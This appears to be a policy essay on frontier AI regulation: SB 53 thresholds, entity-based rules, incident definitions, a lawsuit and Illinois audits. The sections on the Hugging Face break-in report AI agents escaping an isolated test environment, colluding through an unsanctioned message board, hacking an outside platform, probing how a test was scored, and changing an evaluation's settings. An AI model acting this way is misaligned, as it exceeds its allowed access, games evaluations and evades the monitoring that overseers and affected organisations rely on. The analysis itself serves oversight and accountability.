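Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, so readers may notice no difference at first. But Anthropic could stop publishing them, because disclosure for these models is still voluntary, with all the gaps that the Foundation Model Transparency Index found in voluntary disclosure.

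Nobody outside the company can check Kaplan's figure either, and it doesn't show how much compute any particular model used. Anthropic may have a reason to understate its compute to the public, since a low figure makes its researchers look efficient. It might also have a reason to understate it to a regulator, which is a good argument for letting the state see the records.

To keep SB 53's definitions from going out of date, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change them. It has to consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The department can only advise. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general make some adjustments by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power.

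The easiest change would be to lower the threshold to the EU's 10<sup>25</sup>. A federal bill that Sacks says Anthropic wrote would do this, and in October Sacks objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Kaplan's figures weaken part of this objection, because they suggest that 10<sup>25</sup> is much closer to the frontier than Sacks believed. But the cost of training supports the objection. If a chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost about $14 million. Plenty of startups could afford that, and the price will probably keep falling.

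Regulators could also look for a better measure than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan is willing to collaborate on shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which now teaches models much of what makes them useful. A limit on loss would therefore leave out reinforcement learning, as the simple compute formula does.

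### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, then a policy researcher, and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment. Their rules would cover companies based on the size of their AI effort, for example whether they spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would apply to a company's conduct as a whole, including how it secures its research and uses its models internally.

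One of their reasons is that training compute is a poor guide to danger. A developer can make a model more capable without more training compute, by using better methods or by using more compute when the model answers. Kaplan's statement is strong evidence for this reason, since some of the models he described advanced the frontier.

Their other main reason is that many risks are not tied to one finished model. A company might let agents run unchecked on its own network, lose its research secrets to a spy, or train a model that turns out to be deceptive before anyone has decided to sell it. A rule that applies only once a model is released would come too late for all three. Financial regulators already supervise banks in roughly this way, examining the institution as well as each loan.

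The spending figures support them too. Under the same assumptions about chips and rent, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A law based only on single training runs can miss most of such a company's computing. A company's total spending is also easier to check than the compute used for one model, particularly when the company has to publish audited accounts, as Anthropic now does.

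Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach depends on new dangers usually appearing first at the companies that spend the most. That seems right for abilities nobody has had before, but those abilities spread. A small company might build something dangerous by distilling a leading model cheaply or specialising in biology, without spending anything like $1 billion. The legislature admits in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

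A company might also split into smaller firms, or dispute which of its engineers work on AI. Counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue, addresses the simplest kind of split. The accounting would be harder at a company like Amazon, where AI research is mixed with other work.

People who use a model would still need information about that model. A hospital choosing between two Claude models gains little from knowing that Anthropic is well managed. The law could use spending to decide which companies are covered and still require them to report on every major model they release. This would include Claude models below the compute threshold without extending the law to startups.

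The three state laws use revenue, but they do not follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. In California and New York, the revenue test only picks out the larger companies among those that have already crossed the compute threshold. Revenue is also a worse measure than spending, because a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would avoid the duty to publish a safety framework, however powerful its models.

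### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Supporters of SB 53 had worried about similar events, and OpenAI was one of the companies they had in mind.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, and the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, which relies on reporting by Politico. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes a few days later.

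The definition of a critical safety incident explains most of this. SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model and this kills or injures someone.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

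Nobody reported any deaths or injuries at Hugging Face, or damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth condition could apply. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the exception for tests of deception might not cover a test that OpenAI designed to measure hacking ability. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to decide whether an incident meets these conditions, and if it decides the incident doesn't, it has no duty to explain why.

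New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline apply only once an incident meets the definition, so a shorter deadline wouldn't have solved this. Even if OpenAI had filed a report in California, the public would not have seen it.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. An agent here is one running copy of a model, so hundreds of agents can be copies of just a few models. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

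These findings changed what the incident meant. A single agent leaving a badly built test environment suggests a fault in the environment, whereas hundreds of agents working together through a channel their developer had not approved suggest a problem with monitoring and with the agents themselves. No one could have learned which had happened from OpenAI's name alone, or from a test score showing that its models were good at hacking.

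METR had no legal power to demand OpenAI's records, so its investigation depended on access that OpenAI could have refused. SB 53 requires companies to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model, but it doesn't require them to give investigators access after an incident.

Soon after the details became public, members of Congress demanded urgent action to establish what had happened and prevent a repeat (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047.

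OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked California to strengthen it. Constantin reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for serious incidents. It would define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it might not fit the next incident. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* quotes OpenAI's account of a separate episode that month, in which five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation. No other organisation's security was involved, so OpenAI's definition would exclude it. OpenAI separately proposes stronger protection for developers' internal systems, but that is a different duty from reporting when the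 protection fails.

Securities law produced a more binding account of a similar event, in Anthropic's prospectus.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the break-in a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The central allegation is therefore about how OpenAI ran its tests, not about a missing report or a false label. If the incident fell outside SB 53, as Politico reported, the state had little choice but to sue on other grounds.

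Still, without the disclosures in OpenAI's announcement and METR's findings, the state would have known far less about what to allege. To show that the harm was foreseeable, the state will also want evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand. Constantin links to an account of a breakout by OpenAI's agents that had gone on for months before the hack. A court can order the company to hand over internal messages and make its staff answer questions under oath, which no reader of a system card can do.

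A court case meets Bovens's definition of accountability in full, but it is slow, and this one began only after the harm was done.

Two days after California sued, the state published proposals to act earlier. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit how AI is used to design its own successors. The legislature would have to turn most of this into law.

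### Audits from 2028

Illinois law requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their procedures work.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. According to DLA Piper, the report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. Such an audit might have found weaknesses in how OpenAI isolated its test agents, if its framework covered the subject. It would be less useful if the framework itself were too weak, since a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

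The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. Financial auditors have a strong reason to resist pressure from clients, because investors can sue them over accounts they certified. Illinois, however, gives nobody outside government a right to sue under SB 315. California may avoid some of the danger that auditors will yield to this pressure through two newly signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. They create a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, and provide for independent organisations to assess AI systems.

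Independence can also be harder to maintain when people move between AI companies, regulators and auditors. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, recommends stronger independent assessment and says the government must receive enough information about serious incidents. It discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives incident reports, and Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Expertise is so scarce that regulators and auditors will often have to hire people who have worked for the companies they check.

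Illinois developers must publish a summary of each audit and a copy of the report. They can first redact whatever they consider necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. An official who suspected a company of removing an embarrassing finding would therefore start with the same redacted report as the public.
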